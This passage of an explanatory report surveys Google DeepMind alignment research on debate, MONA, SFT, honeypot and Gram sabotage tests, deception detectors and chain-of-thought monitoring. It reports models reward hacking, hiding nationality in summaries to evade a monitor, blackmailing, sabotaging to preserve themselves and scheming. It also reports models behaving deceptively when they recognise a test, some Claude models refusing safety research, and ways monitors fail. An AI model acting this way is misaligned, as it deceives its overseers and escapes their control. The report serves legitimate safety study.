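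The researchers prompted models to debate but didn't train them to, while the theory concerns debaters trained until neither can improve. Their models were also far weaker than those of 2026. The results therefore provide little evidence for or against debate as a training method. The team planned to make its judges better stand-ins for people and then train the debaters.

Most of the team's effort in this area has gone into newer experiments on debate, but these were still unpublished in July 2026, so its public work since 2024 has mostly been theory and the study of raters described below. Some of the theory was done with outside researchers, including *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by a different group, develops methods that use one prover instead of two debaters. This is a direct alternative to the approach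 of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who argued in 2023 that competition made efficient checking possible when it depends on human judgement. Researchers working with the Australian AI Safety Institute published *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

Other groups have also studied oversight in practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a method for controlling AI agents while they are in use, describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the probability of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. Even a successful experiment by ASAT would leave this question open, because debate might work across a small gap and fail across a large one.

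### Checking facts with an AI's help

AI can also help human raters directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, then compared their ratings with careful labels from skilled raters. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

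The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average person. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised the human figure to 80.6%. But the majority verdict was more accurate than the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. When the researchers used human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

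The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They drew raters from the same pool, including some from the first experiment, and split them into ten groups. One group worked unaided, while the others each saw different parts of the AI's work. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the most informative groups.

| What the raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
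|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters trusted the AI too much when they saw its conclusions. Its reasoning and verdicts helped them when correct but misled them when wrong, and the AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. Showing its confidence did not solve the problem, even though that confidence was low and fairly accurate. Raters who saw only the quotations still had to reach their own verdict. ASAT had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always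 defer to the AI.

The short debate avoided this overtrust but did not improve accuracy. The raters may have ignored it, since it gave them twice as much text as any other version. The AI also had not been trained to argue for both sides. The experiment is therefore a weak test of debate with human judges.

In the best arrangement, groups of raters used the search results and quotations to judge the difficult sentences, and the AI judged the rest. This reached 91.3% accuracy, with about 29% fewer errors than the AI alone. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some of the raters had practised in earlier rounds.

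In a later round, more practised raters reached 82.7% accuracy without help on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than working alone. The right kind of help therefore depends on the raters' skill, and developers would have to keep testing it as people and AIs improve. These tests need trustworthy labels, which will become harder to get on tasks where no expert is more reliable than the AI.

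### MONA

Debate and rater assistance are meant to improve the supervisor. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead changes training so that the AI has less reason to learn plans the supervisor doesn't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a high but undeserved reward later.

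In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An action can therefore pay off because of what it makes possible ten steps later, whether or not anyone understands why. With MONA, the agent maximizes only

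r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

r_I is the immediate reward for the step. r_A, the approval, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea.

One experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote tests for the program, and a second model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests.

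Suppose a model must write tests for a program that counts the vowels in a word, not counting y, and then write the program. Easy tests might use only words like "sky" and "fly", for which the correct answer is 0. These tests are all correct, so the first step earns a reward of 1. A program that always answers 0 passes them, so the second step also earns 1. Varied tests earn 1 too, but they make the program harder to write, so the second step might earn only 0.7. Ordinary training credits the first step with both rewards, a total of 2 for easy tests and 1.7 for varied ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step only with its own reward, which is 1 either way, so the model has no incentive to make its tests easier.

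With ordinary training, the model scored well on its own tests and badly on separate, high-quality ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the separate ones, even though the researchers gave both versions the same feedback. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve. The result therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice.

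In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summary. Nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same teacher's finances more negatively when she was English than when she was Welsh. With MONA, it got about the best score possible without using nationality.

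MONA's protection depends on how developers produce the approval. In one variant, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The model learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because the copy responded to the tone and got better results. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks useful without seeing how it turns out.

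Because of this restriction, a MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, and it will miss good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. The experiments used small problems and do not show how much performance a modern agent would lose on tasks that take hours.

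MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. The model in the programming experiment could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or mislead the overseer about how useful a step is. Developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which becomes harder as models can do more in a single action.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because reward hacking was still detectable and could do only limited damage. They recommended more monitoring first, but warned that an agent trained in the ordinary way against a monitor may learn to evade it, for example by compressing malicious code so that a scanner doesn't recognize it. They recommended considering MONA earlier if developers could not tolerate even rare, well-hidden failures. MONA works better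 with a more perceptive overseer, who can approve more of the good strategies an agent might find. If debate eventually works, it could reduce the performance lost by using MONA.

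## How does the team train and test Gemini for alignment?

For years ASAT left training current Gemini models to other teams, partly because Gemini's immediate priorities took so much effort. ASAT preferred methods such as debate that might still work on a superintelligence. It reversed this policy with a research area called Deep Alignment, which was still new enough in July 2026 that Farquhar and Shah expected its work to keep changing.

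The team reversed course because alignment methods may transfer to later models, early choices may last, and a near-future Gemini may itself drive AI research. Shah and Farquhar's example of a lasting choice is whether to keep models' written reasoning readable, since careless training could make it unreadable. The third reason would be enough to justify the work, since Google would have to align that model even if the methods didn't transfer to others.

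Shah and Farquhar do not name a head of Deep Alignment. Its published studies appeared in mid-2026 in a series of informal updates from the interpretability team, so the two areas overlap. Josh Engels posted the first two studies described below, and Callum McDougall posted the third.

### Which training stage matters

In post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before reinforcement learning. In SFT, a model learns from prompts paired with good responses, often written by another model, called the teacher.

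For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, researchers took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them Gemini's usual SFT data and stopped there. They compared these copies with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages. The tests measured:

- whether the model broke rules when it was under pressure to reach a target
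- how often it chose the wrong option in alignment dilemmas, and how often it recognized a test
- how often it answered harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless ones that looked harmful
- whether it cheated when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it could not edit
- how it behaved on 50,000 random, anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models

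The two groups of models had very similar scores, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that SFT is a good stage for changing Gemini's behavior, though they limited the claim to Gemini and warned that future versions might differ.

One commenter suggested instead that Google's safety training by reinforcement learning may be poor. The experiment cannot rule this out. It also cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it did not include a model without SFT. Reinforcement learning may also matter indirectly, since a teacher model that learned a habit that way can pass it on through the responses it writes.

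### Why deleting bad examples fails

If SFT causes an unwanted behavior, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. This often works surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigates the reason with three of Gemini's habits:

- Negative emotion, which the researchers measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong and scoring the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
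- Date confusion, which is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test used 800 requests to summarize documents from that year.
- Blackmail, in a highly contrived scenario adapted from an existing test.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show these habits. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same prompts several times, changing only the source of the responses. Blackmail and date confusion mostly disappeared with Olmo's original responses but persisted with responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Responses by two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also moved Flash's scores toward those models' own. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, regardless of the source of the responses, so its cause probably lies in Gemini's own SFT data.

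Next, to find the examples responsible, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date, and trained Flash on different mixtures.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Present, almost as before |

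Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts that had led to role-play. Gemini seems to blackmail in this scenario largely because it tends to role-play, and anything that transfers that tendency also transfers the blackmail. Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. Using Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the two models had refused was enough to increase it.

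The model therefore develops something close to the original habit even after researchers delete the examples. The researchers ruled out subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes on traits through apparently unrelated data. That requires teacher and student to start from the same network, and Flash and Pro did not. They could not decide between two other explanations. Milder versions of the habit may survive the filter, or the model may infer from the remaining examples what sort of assistant it is supposed to be and add the missing habit to match.

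Replacing responses worked when deletion did not, and developers can do it without knowing which explanation is right. But they need a teacher that lacks the habit, and they have to find the prompts that matter, which these researchers did by guessing. The researchers tested the swaps only on Olmo's prompts, so we don't yet know whether the method works on Gemini's much larger SFT mixture.

### Teaching good traits

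Deep Alignment has also tried to give Gemini good habits. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the researchers wrote a document describing traits they wanted Gemini 3 Flash to have, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn it into two kinds of training data.

The first kind consisted of invented Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini already had the traits. The researchers trained Flash on these between pretraining and SFT, a step called midtraining. The rest was chat data. To make it, Pro invented situations in which a trait would matter and turned them into user questions. Pro answered each question with instructions that described the trait, then revised the answer in a separate conversation. The researchers removed the instructions before training so that Flash would learn to show the trait without being told to.

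The chat data contained only single questions, mostly requests for difficult advice. To find out whether Flash had learned principles or just a style of answering, the researchers tested it in four very different settings:

- Flash played a therapist while another model played a client who tried to get it to confirm delusions.
- It used tools under strong pressure to perform, where cutting corners would help.
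- It handled emails in a situation that threatened its autonomy or conflicted with its goal.
- An auditing model spent five turns trying to make it violate one of the traits, and changed tactics as it went.

Training on the chat data brought mild to significant improvements in all four settings. Midtraining helped in most of them, often adding to the gains from the chat data. Flash's general abilities stayed about the same.

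For many weeks, midtraining gave the researchers no benefit and often damaged the model's abilities. The damage made the safety tests misleading, because a model that has forgotten how to use its tools can look like one that refuses to use them for harm. Starting from a model that had not yet been through SFT seemed to help, as did mixing the new chat data with ordinary SFT data.

The data also had unintended effects. To encourage Flash to check what users wanted, the researchers wrote examples in which it asked users to clarify vague questions. Each example was sensible, but together they trained Flash to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers then used a language model to find repeated patterns in batches of the data, merge them and count them in a larger sample.

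As a test, the team deleted every synthetic training example that opened by validating the user's feelings, because it suspected that these examples encouraged delusions. The share of Gemini Flash's answers that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%, and the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. It still did much better than a version trained without any synthetic data.

Midtraining made Flash much better at listing the desired traits when asked, for example, to name three important values. But early midtrained versions could recite the traits without reliably acting on them in conversation, so asking a model about its values may not show how it will behave.

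### Honeypots in real code

Shah and Farquhar write that an alignment evaluation project is usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are easy to run, but it is unclear how much they matter for existential safety. A test that could expose a deceptively aligned model would be very important, but nobody knows how to build one. The team has therefore built tests that might at least catch less skilled schemers, meaning models that secretly work against their developers.

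*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (2026) describes the honeypot evaluation, in which a model receives an ordinary coding task in one of Google's real codebases for alignment research. The researchers do not plant any weaknesses in the code. The task itself gives a misaligned model a chance to do damage that an aligned model would have no reason to do. This is an alternative to most earlier tests, which put a model in an extreme situation, such as imminent shutdown with no harmless way out. Models often recognize these situations as artificial or treat them as an invitation to play a villain.

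In some tests the model reviews a series of code changes, fixes bugs and suggests improvements. In others it works as a coding agent and adds a feature. One review task includes an upgrade to the system that Google uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model that recognized what the code was for would have a motive to weaken it.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.0 Flash and previews of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Pro, and saw no scheming when they did not prompt the models towards it. They then added prompts that encouraged the models to be aware of their situation or to pursue goals with determination. Only 2 of the 10 prompts led to scheming, and only in 3.1 Pro.

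A test that finds no scheming may simply be unable to detect it, so the researchers also gave 3.1 Pro prompts with hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models. With these prompts, the model schemed more often in every honeypot. This shows that the tests can detect sabotage by a model whose hidden goal comes from a prompt. A model that acquired such a goal in training might behave differently, and Shah and Farquhar doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer.

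In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. A commenter on Google's results pointed out that the British team had found far more awareness of being tested. That team's method shows a model one test transcript and one real transcript and asks which is which. One of the Google researchers had not tried this method and expected it to raise Gemini's figures too, but considered it an upper bound, since a model can spot a test more easily when it knows that one of the two transcripts is a test.

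Building honeypots by hand limits how many codebases they can cover. *AutoHoney* describes an automated pipeline that generates them in production codebases.

### Gram and its investigator

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) gives up some of this realism to cover more situations. It adapts Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an AI auditor simulates a long interaction with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of the model's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the later version added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder for models to recognize.

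Petri covers many kinds of misconduct, and its auditor may push a model towards bad behavior, sometimes by writing misaligned reasoning on the model's behalf. Gram covers only sabotage, in 17 coding and research scenarios. Some give a misaligned AI a reason to preserve itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task but break a rule the user hasn't stated. Gram's auditor can simulate the setting and watch, or try to provoke the model.

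Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the simulated runs, and in up to 8% when the auditor provoked them. Every scenario contains an incentive to sabotage, so these figures are not estimates of how often Gemini sabotages real work. Gemini 3 models produced notably more reasoning about scheming than Gemini 2.5 models.

The researchers attribute most of the sabotage to two tendencies. Gemini plays along with scenarios that seem fictional, even when its role is a misaligned AI. It also pursues goals too hard and ignores limits that a user would take for granted. This second tendency appears to grow as models become more capable, and it could lead an agent to do real damage without any hostile intent.

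Gram uses a second AI, the investigator, to find the cause of a particular failure. The investigator rebuilds the incident as a fixed test and adjusts it until the misbehavior recurs reliably. Then it proposes explanations, changes one feature at a time and measures the effect. This automates the kind of model forensics that the interpretability team had done by hand.

In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up its network), sabotage fell from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%. Removing phrases that called Gemini a powerful agent in a sandbox (a closed test environment) reduced it further. Across the scenarios, sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the setup was more realistic and contained fewer nudges.

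When a commenter asked how much of Gram's signal came from particular trigger phrases, one of the researchers answered that a model too sensitive to such phrases is in effect misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid them all. The researcher also wasn't sure how much a willingness to play a misaligned character differs from being "a hair-trigger away from being misaligned". The researcher's view seems right for an agent with real permissions, because the harm it does is the same whether or not it is playing a role. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. The SFT experiments linked Gemini's blackmail to the same tendency to role-play, which developers can change in training.

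### When Gemini recognizes a test

Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested, and so look safer than it is. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits that concern, because the model misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its sense of being tested.

Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini behaved worse in some alignment evaluations when it recognized them, because it took them for tests of strategic ability. In Gram, recognizing a test usually made Gemini act more safely, but sometimes it concluded that it was supposed to show how well it could deceive, and acted deceptively. In the honeypots, Gemini was more likely to scheme when it assumed that the researchers were testing its ability to scheme or that they expected it to protect itself.

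Alignment test scores may therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Researchers can't apply a standard correction because the direction of the error depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose. When a commenter asked which direction was more common in Gram, one of the researchers declined to give an average because it would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. These problems are a good reason to use real tasks, which rarely made Gemini suspect a test.

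### Why nobody can validate a deception detector

A tool that detected deceptive intent directly, for example with a probe on the model's activations, would avoid much of this trouble. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot currently tell whether such a detector works because they lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

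The detector is meant to catch strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the player is thinking about what an opponent will believe. A stick insect that deceives predators with its body is not, and neither is a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but this is probably more like the dog's whining than the bluff. The loan model in the MONA experiments, which hid an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, could be either. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behavior changes.

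Role-play can also make test results ambiguous. One item in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, the answer treated as dishonest in MASK, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The researchers then showed Gemini prompts from the benchmark and asked what job the prompts' writer probably had. It very often guessed AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made for real users' prompts.

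Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini believed the prompt, its statement was false but honest, and a detector would be correct not to flag it.

All three problems arise because it is hard to work out what a model believes and wants. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs shift with the context. A chatbot also produces only text, so researchers can't compare what it says with what it does.

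Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but insufficient:

- Detecting statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent. Researchers would still have to establish what it knows, and decide whether fiction counts.
- Labelling examples by the model's written reasoning. This works for current models, but a detector validated this way might recognize only deception that the model spells out.
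- Training a known belief into a model. Researchers would still have to check that the model really holds it, and Flash's ability to recite values it did not act on shows why.
- Studying agents in realistic work, where actions can contradict words. Such cases have more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- Training on simple deception and hoping that the detector also works on the strategic kind. It might, but nobody could demonstrate it.

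Better labels might not be enough either, because deception in a language model could lack a common internal signature for a probe to find. A chess program, for example, can repeatedly use the same kind of attack without any internal component for that attack, because it runs a new search for each move.

A detector such as a probe may already work even if the argument is right. But a company would need evidence of that before it paused a launch because of an alarm, especially if the model's behavior looked normal.

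Developers are also limited in what they can claim about a model that raises no alarm. If Gemini sabotaged a honeypot without being prompted to, that would be strong evidence of misalignment, but a clean record could come from a model that is aligned, too weak to scheme, or skilled enough to evade the tests. Google's researchers write that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned", which reasonably describes the models' behavior in these tests but cannot establish their motives. A safety case is stronger when it relies on what a model can do and what monitors would catch, because researchers can test both without knowing the model's motives.

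## What can a model's written reasoning and behaviour reveal?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors can catch far more misbehavior when they read a model's chain of thought than when they see only its actions and answers. This works only if the chain of thought is related to how the model reaches its decisions, and the best-known early experiments suggested that it often isn't.

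In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models began to favor (A) and got more questions wrong. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in questions for newer models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

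### The necessity argument

Around 2024, when ASAT prioritized monitoring experiments, Shah and Farquhar mostly heard that written reasoning was unfaithful and therefore effectively useless. The team thought this was the wrong lesson. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, so its reasoning may be an explanation it produces afterwards. Tasks that take many steps are different because of how a transformer works.

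Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write a token and read it back in. Suppose a network could do 60 steps in one pass, each depending on the one before. A calculation of 600 steps would need ten passes, and the intermediate results would have to go through the text nine times. The text would be the model's working memory, so it would have to contain information that the model used.

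In July 2025, ASAT members and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations published this argument in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper distinguishes between cases where a model needs to think out loud and cases where it merely tends to. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on tasks they might have managed without writing out their reasoning. A monitor can make use of such habits, but they could disappear if, for example, a model learned that people read its reasoning.

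The paper advises developers to measure how well monitors can use their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If training made the reasoning harder to monitor, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Shah and Farquhar believe that ASAT's work helped bring about a "tentative industry consensus" that chain of thought is worth preserving. It is hard to tell how much ASAT contributed to that consensus, since people at the other leading laboratories co-wrote the paper.

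The argument has limits, most of which Korbak and colleagues point out themselves:

- It shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but the incriminating part could still stay inside the network.
- It does not show that people can understand the text. They usually can, because models learn from human writing in pretraining, but that is an observation about today's models.
- Some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.
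- As models become able to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks require writing.

The argument also has some empirical support. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, cites research by GDM and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which reasoning became more faithful as tasks became harder.

### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can do without writing depends partly on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of this called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step.

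A tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9:

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. That is 2 steps, since all four neurons can work at once.
2. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That is 4 steps.
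3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a gigantic table of every possible answer would make any model look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · log₂T, where T is the number of tokens it reads. The bound is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text would add only 20 steps.

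Other designs have much greater depth. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the size of the activations, and R is the number of reasoning steps the model takes in unreadable vectors instead of words.

| Design | How depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden results from one token to the next | (L + T) · log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of words | R · L · (log T + log D) |
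| Model with a lasting memory of stored activations | No limit |

A transformer that replaced 1,000 written tokens with 1,000 unreadable vectors would therefore have about 1,000 times the depth. Developers can calculate this depth before training, so it is a practical basis for a rule about which designs to avoid.

The bounds can be loose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a calculator whose bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They also used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But in the newer Gemma 4 family, the calculator gives a bound of 21,235 for the 26B mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger, ordinary 31B model.

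The choice of readable points matters far more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, or whether training pushed that point to resemble human writing. Neither check is precise.

### DiffusionGemma

That choice matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block up to 48 times instead of writing from left to right. After each revision, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens. People can read the tokens directly, but not the vectors.

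In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the bound on the depth is 608,016 if the states between revisions are unreadable, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The larger figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

To find out which figure was more accurate, the researchers reduced the information in the vectors. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 real user prompts. With the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or at a similar word, even in the earliest revisions.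 Keeping the top eight left many tokens with no obvious meaning. These were probably noise, though the researchers could not rule out hidden reasoning.

Shah had predicted a similar result in December 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that a model passing on blends of words would probably perform about as well if only the top two tokens were kept and the rest deleted. DiffusionGemma needed more than two tokens, but the result broadly supported his prediction.

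Monitors given the models' answers and reasoning did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But most answers in these tests ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma completes each canvas before starting the next, so this was a weak test of what happens within a canvas.

Case studies of DiffusionGemma found reasoning steps that were not visible in the final text. Asked to count the square numbers between 400 and 800 and to state the answer first, the model initially put 9, filled in the reasoning below and then changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it.

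Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results depend on this model's design and training, which keep the vectors close to those for real words. With enough reinforcement learning, a future model might use the same vectors to carry information no one could read.

### Measuring and protecting readable reasoning

A model can have a low opaque serial depth and still write gibberish, so the team also measures the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade other models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, which must be in the user's language. Coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach the answer. Chinese reasoning in reply to an English question would score 0 for legibility but could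 still score 4 for coverage.

The researchers graded only correct answers to hard questions. On easy questions, a model might write its reasoning after it has already reached an answer, and a wrong answer might just mean that the model was confused. They checked the grader by damaging good examples, such as by deleting key steps, and its scores fell as expected. All five models scored at least 95% for both legibility and coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.8% and 99.4%, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest scores, 97.3% and 95.3%.

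These scores are for models that are not trying to hide anything. The grading cannot show whether the reasoning produced the answer, and the researchers present it as an easy-to-run early warning rather than a test of deceptive models.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less readable, and many researchers treat any reward based on that reasoning as dangerous. ASAT researchers developed a more precise rule. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the model's output and a part that depends only on its written reasoning. Training is likely to damage readability when an honest description of how the model earns its output reward would lower its reasoning reward. For example, if cheating on a coding test earns full marks but any mention of cheating is penalised, the model can learn to cheat without mentioning it.

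Many rewards do not conflict in this way. A model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters can still describe everything it does, and rewarding sound steps in a mathematical proof may even make the text more useful. In experiments with two small tasks, one of them tracking a series of coin flips, monitoring became much less effective after training with conflicting rewards but stayed effective after training with the others. Training with conflicting rewards was also much harder, which may explain why some earlier studies found no damage to monitoring.

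To use the rule, developers need to know how the model earns its output reward. They often don't know this when a model discovers a new way to cheat, which is when they need the monitor most. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully solve the problem either, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing. Developers can also train against the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did so in about 8% of the training episodes of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

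### How long will it last?

In the interview that Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025, Shah gave a median estimate of four or five years before monitoring chains of thought would stop working, though he was unsure of the exact figure. Many people worried that this would happen within a year or two.

Shah had two main reasons. AI chips get their power from doing many calculations at once, so pretraining is efficient only if the chain of dependent steps stays short. Models also learn to reason in human language during pretraining, which affects them far more than today's reinforcement learning does. He therefore thought it would be surprising if reinforcement learning soon produced a whole new language for reasoning.

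Some later findings support him. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used an extra stage of training to strengthen the link between reasoning and output, and recovered most or all of the monitorability that three deliberately damaged models had lost.

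The case for a shorter period became stronger in the autumn of 2026. A news report in September said OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which means running activations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said this might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far if the report was true (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several experts interviewed for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

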